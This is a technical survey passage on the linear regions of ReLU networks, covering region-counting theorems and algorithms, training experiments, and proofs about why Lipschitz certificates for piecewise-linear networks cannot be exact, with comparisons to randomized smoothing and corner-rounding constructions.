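The first paper left open how many regions a random network has in two or more dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, answered this for proper activation regions, the full-dimensional sets on which the same neurons are active. Besides the two density assumptions, their theorem requires a limit on the size of every neuron's gradient (on all its moments, not just the average) and a limit on how concentrated the biases are. No two neurons may share weights, which excludes convolutional layers. For N neurons and d inputs, with N at least d, the expected number of regions per unit volume in any sufficiently large cube is then at most

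(T·N)ᵈ / d!,

where T depends only on the limits for gradients and biases.

A single layer of N neurons in general position on d inputs has C(N, 0) + … + C(N, d) regions, which is close to Nᵈ/d! when N is much larger than d. The deep network's bound grows the same way. Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that the number of regions in the whole input space should also be about Nᵈ/d! for any arrangement of the neurons. For three layers of 32 neurons on two inputs, this estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. By the Montúfar formula, the same network can have at least 34,668,544 regions with hand-picked weights.

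A few networks could have far more regions than the average. This does not happen with a single layer, where almost all choices of weights give the same number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick expect depth to affect the variance of the count but have not proved it.

The theorem in d dimensions gives little information about image networks. When a network has no more neurons than inputs, the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ, the number of possible on-off patterns. Even the informal estimate Nᵈ/d! falls below 2ᴺ only once the network has about three times as many neurons as inputs, which means more than 9,000 neurons for CIFAR-10. Most of what we know about typical counts in image networks therefore comes from counting regions along lines and planes through the input space.

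### Counting the regions of a given network

Linear regions along a line segment are easy to count exactly, and Qi and colleagues give the procedure. For each first-layer neuron, it solves one linear equation to find the point, if any, where that neuron switches, then cuts the segment at those points. It repeats this step on each resulting interval for the second layer, and so on through the last layer. The final number of intervals is the region count.

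This procedure cuts wherever a neuron switches, even if the output does not bend there. In the three-ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂), consider the segment from (3, −1) to (3, 1). The output is 3 along the whole segment, so the segment lies in one linear region, but two neurons switch at x₂ = 0, so the procedure returns two intervals. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close. The main exception is where a whole layer is inactive and many activation regions merge into one linear region.

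To count regions in a plane, Hanin and Rolnick keep a list of polygons and add the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. A new neuron's weighted sum is affine on each polygon, so the neuron cuts a polygon if the sum is positive at some corners and negative at others. Qi and colleagues instead start from one region, compute its borders, cross each border to find a neighbour, and continue until no new region meets the chosen area. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that a region in a fully connected ReLU network has at most 2d neighbours on average, for any width and depth and almost all weights. The number of borders to cross per region therefore stays moderate, but a complete search becomes impossible because there are too many regions.

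Stargalla and colleagues studied whether regions can be counted without listing them. For a network with one hidden layer, an efficient algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region, but counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. To prove this, they convert another problem, counting the pieces into which given hyperplanes cut a space, into one of counting regions. The hardness comes from special positions, such as many hyperplanes passing through one point. For weights in general position, the formula for a single layer gives the count directly.

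With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. Stargalla and colleagues translate a logical formula into a network whose inputs stand for the formula's variables. The network's output is zero except in tiny cubes around the points that encode solutions, so if the formula has no solution, the network is constant and has one region. With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, they can make the network have at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions whenever a solution exists. An algorithm that could distinguish one region from 2ⁿ + 1 or more would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution, so approximating the count to within any factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 is also NP-hard.

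They also derived a limit on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis were true, no algorithm could count the regions of a network with two or more hidden layers and n inputs in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. In October 2026, however, OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that the hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so this limit is no longer supported. The refutation does not itself provide a fast way to count regions. The NP-hardness and #P-hardness proofs do not depend on the hypothesis and still hold, although they exclude efficient algorithms only if P differs from NP (or, for exact counting, under the corresponding assumption about #P).

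All these results concern the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks, which seem to have fewer regions, might allow faster algorithms. So far, exact counts exist mostly for small networks with two or three inputs and along lines or planes through larger input spaces.

### Counts during training

The expected-count theorems hold for any random weights that meet their assumptions, including weights after training. But Hanin and Rolnick point out that gradients are not guaranteed to stay small, or biases to stay spread out, during training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the count stays low.

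In the first paper, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected ReLU networks of several sizes on MNIST and reached test accuracies of 95–98%. They counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines in each of six runs. Before training, the number of regions was very close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early on, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). The starting biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so nearly all the switching surfaces initially passed close to the origin, which every line crosses. The initial counts therefore reflect the regions near the origin more than those near a digit.

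For the second paper, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, or 1,800 for three layers of 20, and again changed little. As neurons are added to such networks, the number of regions along a line grows in proportion to N, and the number on a plane grows in proportion to N². Whether the new neurons form extra layers or widen existing ones makes little difference.

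A digit classifier may not need more regions, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on tasks where more regions should help. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, so that a network with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorize individual images. Along a line, this network could have up to 33³ = 35,937 pieces, but the average stayed close to 96, its number of neurons, and rose only slightly with the share of random labels. They also trained a network of the same size to memorize random points in a plane, each with one of two labels. The number of regions rose from about 4,608 by at most a small factor. The increase was larger with more points, until there were too many and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights did not produce a much larger count.

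In 2026, Qi and colleagues repeated the random-point task with the same layer widths and longer training, and counted the regions exactly within the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Random points | Regions before training | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
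| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

The region count peaks at 500 points and then falls sharply. Qi and colleagues call this drop "expressivity saturation" and describe it as reduced use of regions on more complex tasks. After 10,000 epochs on 5,000 points, the network had 579 regions with a different initial weight distribution and 962 with a different optimizer, both still below the starting count.

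With 10,000 random points, the network no longer formed a useful decision boundary. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network too small to memorize them can do little better than give nearly the same output everywhere, which takes few regions. The bottom rows of the table may therefore reflect a failure to fit the data more than a general effect of difficulty. The top rows are consistent with Hanin and Rolnick, since the network formed more regions when it had more to memorize and could still memorize it.

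Results with three inputs are less dramatic, perhaps because training lasted only 100 epochs. A network with three layers of 32 neurons had 12,657 regions in a cube before training, 12,209 after training on 10,000 random points, and 6,163 after training on 100,000. A network with three layers of 16 neurons started with 868 regions and ended with 1,281 after training on 10,000 points and 608 after training on 100,000.

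Another experiment by Qi and colleagues is more relevant to rounding a corner, because the target has a known number of pieces. They trained networks with three layers of equal width to reproduce piecewise-linear functions of one variable, and counted a run as successful if the error never exceeded 0.02. They looked for the smallest network that succeeded in at least two of three runs.

| Pieces in the target | Neurons needed according to the lower bound | Smallest successful network |
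|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | none up to 192 |
| 32 | 7 | none up to 192 |

Four ReLUs in one layer can represent any continuous function of one variable with four linear pieces, but training needed 108 neurons to find one. The exact neuron counts depend on the training budget and come from only three runs each, which may be why the target with eight pieces needed more neurons than the one with 12. Still, the gap is so wide that the number of regions a network could have is a poor guide to the shapes it will learn. Similarly, a proof that a small network can round a corner would not show that training finds the weights to do it.

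### Training methods that change the count

The training objective also affects the count. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares supervised training, which uses class labels, with self-supervised training, which does not. A self-supervised network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image, such as a cropped copy and a blurred one. The methods SimCLR and MoCo also push apart the outputs for different images, while SimSiam and BYOL do not. Muthivhi and van Zyl trained networks with the same basic architecture for 100 epochs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, then counted regions on a plane through three images from different classes.

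| Method | Labels | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss | yes | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon | yes | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | no | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | no | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | no | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
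| BYOL | no | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

A study comparing self-supervised and supervised networks concludes that self-supervised methods need substantially fewer linear regions for comparable accuracy. The self-supervised networks did mostly have fewer regions, although on MNIST, MoCo had more than the network trained with the supervised triplet loss. But every self-supervised network was less accurate than every supervised one, so the comparison does not hold accuracy fixed. Learning rates also differed between methods.

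The same data are evidence against using region count to measure a network's quality. On Fashion-MNIST, the triplet-loss network had about half as many regions as the classifier but was more accurate. On MNIST, MoCo had twice as many regions as SimCLR but was 17 percentage points less accurate.

A very low region count can be a warning sign that training is failing. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component of SimSiam that keeps the network from giving the same output for every image. Within about 150 training steps, only 5% of the initial regions remained. The spread of the network's outputs, a more common indicator of this failure, did not begin its steady decline until step 400.

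In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) tried instead to create more regions near the data. Within one region, the weighted sum z of a later neuron is affine in the input, so the distance from an input x to the surface where the neuron switches is |z(x)| divided by the length of z's gradient. If this distance is small enough, the surface cuts through the neighbourhood of x and adds at least one activation region there. Wei and colleagues therefore penalize the size of the weighted sums early in training and reduce the penalty later.

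The penalty doesn't necessarily move any surface. Dividing a neuron's weights and bias by ten divides both z and its gradient by ten, so the neuron switches exactly where it did before. The theorem assumes the gradient stays fixed, but it can change during training. The method still worked on toy data consisting of 500 random points in a square. Exact enumeration found more regions with the penalty than without it, both in a plain five-layer network and in one with skip connections, and with or without batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network.

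Wei and colleagues also tried the penalty on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs. With it, four standard networks became accurate sooner, and their final accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. Counting regions in networks this large was not feasible, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty created regions. One of the four, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, uses smooth activations and has no linear regions of the kind the theorem describes. It improved in the same way, which suggests that the penalty can speed up training for other reasons. Wei and colleagues do not attribute the transformer's improvement to regions either.

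### Regions, boundaries and robustness

Neither of those 2026 experiments measured robustness. Hanin and Rolnick proposed that linear regions are connected to robustness through the distance from an input to the nearest border of its region. They proved that for random weights the average distance is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, N. In networks trained on MNIST, they measured the distance at 10,000 random points with the same pixel averages and variances as the digits. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, and points from the training or test images gave similar results. Individual distances varied by many orders of magnitude.

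They suggest that this distance is a rough lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different predictions. This estimate is unreliable near a decision boundary, which can run through a region. In Leino's example with max(x₁, x₂), the input (0.1, −5) is about 3.6 from the border between the two regions but only 0.1 from a change of class.

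A useful certificate also has to extend much further than the nearest border. For a network with 192 neurons, the measured range corresponds to an average distance of 0.002 to 0.008 to the nearest border. A common radius for MNIST certificates, with pixel values from 0 to 1, is 1.58, which is at least about 200 times as long. Whether the prediction holds over such a distance depends on how the function changes across many regions. Some methods make certification easier by training networks to have larger regions, but they do this by pushing borders away from the training examples, not by lowering the total number of regions.

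The pieces of the decision boundary are more closely connected with predictions than the linear regions are. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) counted these pieces exactly in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* and found that robust training reduces their number. This does not necessarily contradict the proposal to tighten certificates with more regions. A network can become more robust by losing unnecessary bends in its boundary, and extra regions near a remaining corner might still bring the certified radius closer to the true one.

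In Leino's example, the remedy is to round the level sets in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. This adds linear regions but can leave the two-piece decision boundary unchanged, so the proposal does not require more boundary pieces. Neither the boundary-piece count nor the total region count would show whether the new regions are in that quadrant.

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) measure how dense the linear regions are where the data lie. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper connects this density to optimization and to the features a network learns. In Gaines and Bi's experiments with synthetic data and three benchmark datasets, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than regions that did not.

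The density of regions near the data still gives every region the same weight, however slight the bend at its border. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba et al., 2022) argues that density alone may fail to capture how nonlinear a large modern network is, because the network can compute nearly the same function on neighbouring regions. A thousand such regions may together change the slope of the margin less than one sharp corner does. Slight bends can form a rounded corner, but they help a certificate only if they lie around that corner and their changes of slope add up to the full turn.

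## Proofs that piecewise-linear networks cannot be certified exactly

Leino proves that Lipschitz certificates for piecewise-linear networks cannot be exact in general. The proof uses the fact that inputs at a fixed distance from a corner of the decision boundary form a curve, which the network's flat-sided level sets cannot match.

### What exact certification requires

For a fixed radius ε, the robust region of a classifier is the set of inputs whose true radius is at least ε, and the certified region is the set that a method certifies at ε. A sound method certifies only robust inputs, so its certified region lies inside the robust region. Certification is exact when the two regions are the same.

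Exact certification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no efficient method can do it for every network unless P = NP. Some methods do certify piecewise-linear networks exactly, but they take exponential time. Leino therefore sets a weaker goal than exact certification of every network. Training can choose among many sets of scores that give the same predictions, and this choice can change the certified region without changing the robust region, which depends only on the predictions.

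A hypothesis class is the set of functions that training can choose from, such as all piecewise-linear networks. Leino calls a certification method complete on a hypothesis class if, for every decision boundary that the class can produce, at least one function in the class has that boundary and a certified region equal to the robust region. The method may fail on all the other functions with that boundary.

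Leino calls a method piecewise-linear limited if, on every piecewise-linear network, the inputs it only just certifies form a piecewise-linear set, meaning one with finitely many flat pieces. Leino states in Theorem 1 that no such method is complete on the class of piecewise-linear networks.

### The proof for one corner

A single boundary is enough to prove the theorem, and Leino uses max(x₁, x₂) = 0, the right-angled corner from the running example. Where both coordinates are positive, the inputs at distance ε from the boundary satisfy

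√(x₁² + x₂²) = ε,

which is a quarter circle. (The printed proof has 0 on the right-hand side, which would leave only the origin.) Every network with this boundary has the quarter circle as part of the edge of its robust region, whatever its weights. The edge of the certified region consists of finitely many straight segments. A straight line meets a circle at most twice, so k segments share at most 2k points with the quarter circle, which has infinitely many. The two regions therefore differ, however many linear regions the network has.

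Proposition 3 states that Lipschitz certification is piecewise-linear limited. The margin m(x) is piecewise linear because it is the smallest of several piecewise-linear score differences. The certified radius m(x)/K equals ε exactly where m(x) = εK, and this level set has flat sides. A loose bound on K gives a different level set, which also has flat sides. Together with Theorem 1, this implies Corollary 4, which states that Lipschitz certification is not complete on the class of piecewise-linear networks. Leino suggests that some certificates based on convex relaxations have the same limitation.

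The corollary does not apply to every boundary. Inside a convex polygon, the distance to the edge is the smallest of the distances to the lines along its sides, which is piecewise linear. Lipschitz certificates can therefore be exact if each class occupies only convex pieces. For example, if two classes alternate between the four quadrants of the plane, the margin min(|x₁|, |x₂|) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and equals the true radius everywhere. Leino's example has a quarter circle because class 1 fills three quadrants and wraps around the corner.

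Nor does the corollary limit certified accuracy on a test set, which contains finitely many inputs. Suppose that any two of n labelled inputs from opposite classes are at least 2ε apart. Give each input s a target value g(s), which is ε for one class and −ε for the other, and let U be the set of unit vectors that point from one of these inputs to another. Then the function

h(x) = max over s of [ g(s) − max over u in U of u·(x − s) ]

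is piecewise linear, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and equals the target value at all n inputs. If the sign of h determines the class, a Lipschitz certificate with K = 1 certifies every one of them at radius ε. This construction can use almost n³ affine terms, and nothing ensures that it classifies new inputs correctly. So for a finite data set, exactness is not the obstacle.

### Exact certificates from the distance function

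Leino's Theorem 2 states that Lipschitz certification is complete on the class of all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. For any boundary in this class, the proof gives the predicted class at x the score d(x), the distance from x to the boundary, and every other class the score 0. The predictions stay the same, and the margin at x is d(x).

It remains to show that the difference between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Take two inputs, x and x′.

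- If both have the same predicted class, the difference changes by at most |d(x) − d(x′)|. Let a be the boundary point nearest to x′. Then d(x) ≤ ‖x − a‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + d(x′). The same argument with x and x′ exchanged shows that the two distances differ by at most ‖x − x′‖.
- If they have different predicted classes, the difference changes by at most d(x) + d(x′). The straight segment from x to x′ crosses the boundary at some point a, so d(x) + d(x′) ≤ ‖x − a‖ + ‖a − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

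With K = 1, the certified radius is d(x), which is the true radius. The same scores work for every input and every ε.

For two classes, these scores amount to the signed distance function. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives nearly the same proof and calls the result a classical fact. Its lemma assumes only that a path within the input space connects any two inputs, but the argument for inputs of different classes works only if the straight segment between them also lies in that space. It does for images, because their valid pixel values form a box. *Pay attention to your loss* also contains a two-class version, and adds that a single step of length d(x) from x along the gradient, towards the boundary, reaches the nearest adversarial example.

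In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had already proved a weaker result for finite sets of inputs. They divide the space into cells, each containing the points nearest to one input. The score is the distance to the cell walls that separate different classes. Theorem 2 extends the result to all inputs at once.

Theorem 2 proves only that suitable scores exist. Writing them down requires d(x), the true radius, which takes too much computation to find. The theorem therefore moves the hard computation from certification to training, without showing that training can do it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson warned in 2021 that training may not easily find such networks. In *Pay attention to your loss*, a MinMax network learned the distances to a jagged boundary, a Koch snowflake after four subdivisions, but its training data included the correct distance at each of 160,000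 pixels, whereas image classifiers have only class labels to learn from.

The theorem also does not show that smooth activation functions are enough. Where both coordinates are negative in Leino's example, the signed distance function is max(x₁, x₂), which has a crease along the diagonal. A network made only of smooth functions can't reproduce that crease, and a piecewise-linear network can't reproduce the quarter circle, so a network needs both creases and curves to match the signed distance function exactly. This is compatible with Leino's proposal, which, according to a footnote, requires only activations that allow curved functions.

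Some recent certified networks already combine the two. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a piecewise-linear activation but add a final pooling step that takes the square root of a sum of squares. Corollary 4 therefore does not cover their network. One such square root is enough for Leino's corner, because the margin

√(max(0, x₁)² + max(0, x₂)²) − max(0, −max(x₁, x₂))

is exactly the signed distance. Hu and colleagues chose the pooling step to keep the Lipschitz constant of the whole network at 1, not to round corners.

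When a network has only one input, its decision boundary consists of separate points, so it has no corners and the signed distance function is piecewise linear. Leino's argument therefore does not imply that certificates are loose, but the layerwise bound can still make them so. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, study the signed distance function for a boundary at −1, 0 and 1, which equals x + 1 up to −½, −x between −½ and ½, and x − 1 beyond ½. They prove that no MinMax network can compute this function if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They also introduce a piecewise-linear activation with three pieces. Networks that use it under the same constraint can compute this function and every other piecewise-linear function of one variable with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Changing the piecewise-linear activation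 can therefore remove this limit, but not the limit in Corollary 4.

### Corners in many dimensions

Leino estimates how much a corner can matter by considering one where d flat pieces meet at right angles. Class 0 is the part of the space where all d coordinates are negative, so the boundary is max(x₁, …, x_d) = 0. The calculation assumes that the level sets run parallel to the flat pieces, as they do when the margin is the largest coordinate.

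Consider the cube opposite the corner, where every coordinate is between 0 and ε. The margin there is below ε, so the certificate fails throughout the cube. The true radius is ‖x‖, so only the inputs within ε of the corner are non-robust. They fill the part of a ball of radius ε that lies in the cube, which is 1/2ᵈ of the ball. Their share of the cube's volume is

π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2ᵈ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. (Leino's text describes this as the volume of the cube divided by that of the ball's part, but the formula gives the reverse. The text also places the cube outside the robust region, when it should be the certified region.)

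| Dimension of the corner, d | Share of the uncertified cube that is truly non-robust | Largest ratio of true to certified radius, √d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.47 |

In two dimensions, the certificate wrongly rejects about a fifth of the square. In ten, it wrongly rejects more than 99.7% of the cube, because most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies far from any one corner. The worst case is the input (ε, …, ε), which has a margin of ε and a true radius of √d · ε.

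These shares measure volume, so they would describe test images only if the images were spread evenly through such cubes. The loss at a particular input also depends on how many coordinates are positive. If k of them are, the true radius is the length of the vector of those k coordinates and the certified radius is the largest of them, so the ratio is at most √k. An input beyond only two of the flat pieces loses at most a factor of 1.41, even in 3,072 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the extreme ratio of √3,072, about 55, would require 3,072 pieces of the boundary to meet at right angles and an image to lie equally far beyond all of them. Leino offers this as a thought experiment and does not measure the corners of trained networks.

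The assumption of parallel level sets also matters, because additional regions could bend the level sets around the corner. Corollary 4 rules out a perfect match but gives no lower bound on the remaining gap.

### Why a local Lipschitz constant is not enough

The constant K covers the whole input space, but certifying x at radius ε requires only a bound on how fast the margin can change within ε of x. The local Lipschitz constant K_ε(x) is the largest ratio of margin change to distance between any two points within that radius. A method that uses it certifies x when m(x) ≥ ε · K_ε(x). The local constant is never larger than K, so this method can certify more inputs. Using the local constant makes no difference in Leino's MinMax network, because the margin has a slope of 1 in both regions.

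A local constant allows curved certified regions, because K_ε(x) changes when the ball around x first reaches a steeper linear region, and the inputs where this happens can form a curve. The method is not piecewise-linear limited, so Theorem 1 does not apply, but Leino's Theorem 5 proves separately that the method is not complete on piecewise-linear networks.

The theorem generously assumes that the method knows K_ε(x) exactly. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) states that computing the exact local constant is NP-complete, so it trains networks with an upper bound that takes less computation. Even the global constant is NP-hard to compute for two-layer ReLU networks. For three-layer networks, it is also NP-hard to approximate within any multiplicative factor, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*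 (2025) explains.

The proof of Theorem 5 is easiest to follow on the quarter circle at distance ε from the corner, where an exact method must certify every point. Suppose that K_ε varies along the quarter circle. A piecewise-linear function has finitely many slopes, so K_ε can change only in jumps, whereas the margin changes continuously. On the lower side of a jump, the margin is at most ε times the lower constant, because it falls to zero at the corner, a distance ε away. Just across the jump, the margin is almost the same, but certification requires a margin of ε times the higher constant. The method therefore rejects inputs just across the jump, even though their true radius is exactly ε.

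The other possibility is that K_ε equals c along the whole quarter circle. Leino takes c to be the global constant and applies Corollary 4. This step has a gap, because the network could be steeper somewhere else, but the conclusion still holds. Certifying every point on the quarter circle requires a margin of at least cε there. The margin is zero at the corner and can rise no faster than c along each radius, so it must rise at exactly that rate. It therefore equals c‖x‖ throughout the quarter disc. This function is part of a cone, which no finite number of flat pieces can reproduce.

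### Why randomized smoothing is different

Randomized smoothing replaces a base classifier with a new one. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with the base classifier, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that, with two classes, the prediction holds within a radius of

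σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. But p(x) is an average over the noise, so it varies smoothly with x even if the base classifier changes abruptly. Its level sets can therefore curve around a corner, and the method does not share the limitation of piecewise-linear networks.

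In Leino's example, take σ = 1 and the input (3, 4). A noisy copy is assigned class 0 only if the noise makes both coordinates negative, which has probability of about 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. The formula then gives a radius of 5.36. This radius applies to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary has a rounded corner and crosses the diagonal at about (−0.55, −0.55) instead of at the origin. The distance from (3, 4) to this boundary is about 5.76, so the certified radius is 7% too small, compared with 20% for the MinMax network with its original boundary.

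Smoothing therefore avoids the limit on flat-sided level sets, but its certificates are not exact. Cohen and colleagues call their radius tight because no larger one is valid for every base classifier with the same probabilities. The certificate equals the true radius for a linear classifier, which is the worst case, but it can be arbitrarily loose for other classifiers. Suppose a base classifier with one input assigns class −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1, class 1 is more likely at every input, so the smoothed classifier always predicts it and no change to the input can alter the prediction. At zero, however, class 1 has a probability of only 54%, so the certified radius is 0.1. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines a perfect certificate for a smoothed classifier and measures how far certificates based on limited queries to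 the base classifier fall short of it.

In practice, the certificate also depends on sampling, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the aim as estimating the radius at a chosen level of risk. If all of 100,000 noisy copies of (3, 4) receive class 1, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993. This reduces the certified radius from 5.36 to 3.81, which is below the MinMax network's 4. Hu and colleagues report that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but need thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. Most studies have therefore tested at most 1,000 images.

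When Leino wrote in 2023, smoothing had clearly higher certified accuracy than deterministic methods. Leino suggests that its smooth boundaries and certified regions may be one reason. Cohen and colleagues give two others: smoothing works with larger networks, and it doesn't constrain the functions the base classifier can represent. Because smoothing differs from Lipschitz-constrained networks in all these ways, its higher accuracy is weak evidence that piecewise linearity limits the accuracy of deterministic methods.

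## Constructions that round a corner with more regions

Leino's proof rules out an exact match between flat-sided level sets and a quarter circle, but it doesn't rule out a close match. Elementary geometry gives the number of regions a close match needs. The main measure here is the worst ratio, which is the smallest ratio of certified radius to true radius over all inputs. For Leino's corner in the plane, it is 0.707.

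### A corner in the plane

Leino's score max(x₁, x₂) is the larger of two components of the input, one along (1, 0) and one along (0, 1). Directions in between round off the level sets. For a whole number k, take the k + 1 unit vectors

uᵢ = (cos(iπ/2k), sin(iπ/2k)) for i = 0, 1, …, k,

which divide the positive quadrant into k equal angles, and let

m_k(x) = max over i of uᵢ·x.

With k = 1, m_k is Leino's function. With k = 2, it is max(x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, x₂), which has three linear regions. In general, m_k has k + 1 linear regions.

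The new directions do not move the decision boundary. If either coordinate is positive, so is m_k, because the two axes are among the directions. If both are negative, every component is negative and the largest is still max(x₁, x₂). Where only one coordinate is positive, m_k equals that coordinate, which is the true radius. The Lipschitz constant also stays at 1, because every linear piece has a gradient of length 1. Splittgerber (2026) proves in *ExLipBaB* that the constant of a piecewise-linear function is the largest norm among its linear pieces.

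Only the positive quadrant changes. An input x whose nearest direction is at an angle φ has a certified radius of ‖x‖·cos φ and a true radius of ‖x‖. Neighbouring directions are π/(2k) apart, so φ is at most π/(4k), and the lowest ratio of certified to true radius is cos(π/(4k)). This is 0.924 for k = 2, 0.981 for k = 4 and 0.995 for k = 8. At the input (3, 4), which has a true radius of 5, adding just the third region raises the certified radius from 4 to 4.95. The largest loss, as a fraction of the true radius, is about 0.31/k², so doubling k cuts it to about a quarter.

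No other piecewise-linear function can do much better. Close to the corner, a margin with K = 1 has the form g·x on each of finitely many wedges, where g has length at most 1. On a wedge with angle α, the ratio g·x/‖x‖ is at most cos(α/2) along at least one edge. If p wedges share the quadrant, one of them has an angle of at least π/(2p), so the worst ratio is at most cos(π/(4p)). A ratio of 0.995 therefore requires at least eight regions, and the construction above uses nine.

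### The layerwise bound can cancel the gain

The obvious network for m_k has one neuron per direction, followed by MinMax layers that find the largest value. Those later layers have constant 1. The first weight matrix W has the vectors uᵢ as its rows, and its spectral norm grows with k. The two eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to the sum of the squared row lengths, which is k + 1, so the larger one is at least (k + 1)/2 and the norm is at least √((k + 1)/2). The exact value is

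√((k + 1)/2 + ½·cot(π/2k)).

| k | Regions | Worst ratio with exact K = 1 | Layerwise bound | Worst ratio with layerwise bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.924 | 1.41 | 0.653 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.981 | 1.93 | 0.509 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.995 | 2.65 | 0.376 |

With this network and this bound, every added region shrinks the worst certificate. Going from two regions to three lowers the certified radius at (3, 4) from 4 to 3.5. It also shrinks every certificate in the other three quadrants by 29%, although those certificates were exact with two regions.

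The problem comes from measuring layers by their spectral norm. Suppose instead that every row of the first matrix has length at most 1, and that in later layers the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most 1. Then neither a neuron's weighted sum nor a maximum of such sums changes by more than the distance the input moves, so the layerwise bound for m_k under these norms is 1 for every k. Anil and colleagues used these norms to prove that MinMax networks can approximate every single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set. In *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2020) proved that if such a function is piecewise linear with m convex linear regions, a MinMax network within the same norm limits can compute it exactly with at most 3m² + m − 1 neurons.

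So the catch is avoidable in theory, but Anil and colleagues still preferred spectral norms for many of their experiments because such networks are often easier to train. Their proof does not carry over to spectral norms because it stacks the weight matrices of two networks, and two matrices of spectral norm 1 can form a stack with a larger norm.

For a small network, K can also be computed exactly without treating the layers separately. Splittgerber's algorithm does this for ReLU, MinMax and other piecewise-linear activations by repeatedly splitting the input space into smaller parts and discarding those whose upper bound is too low to affect K. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, but it can stop early and still return valid upper and lower bounds.

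### Folding the quadrant

A deeper network can compute the same m₈ with spectral norms of 1 throughout, because sorting a pair of numbers, larger first, is itself a fold. It reflects the half of the plane above the diagonal onto the half below.

The nine directions of m₈ run from 0° to 90° in steps of 11.25° and are symmetric about the diagonal. Swapping the coordinates therefore doesn't change m₈, and after one sort only the five directions from 0° to 45° can give the maximum. These five are symmetric about the line at 22.5°. Rotating the plane by 22.5° moves that line onto the diagonal, and a second sort leaves three directions. Rotating by 11.25° and sorting again leaves two, and rotating by 5.625° and sorting once more leaves one. The output is the component along that direction.

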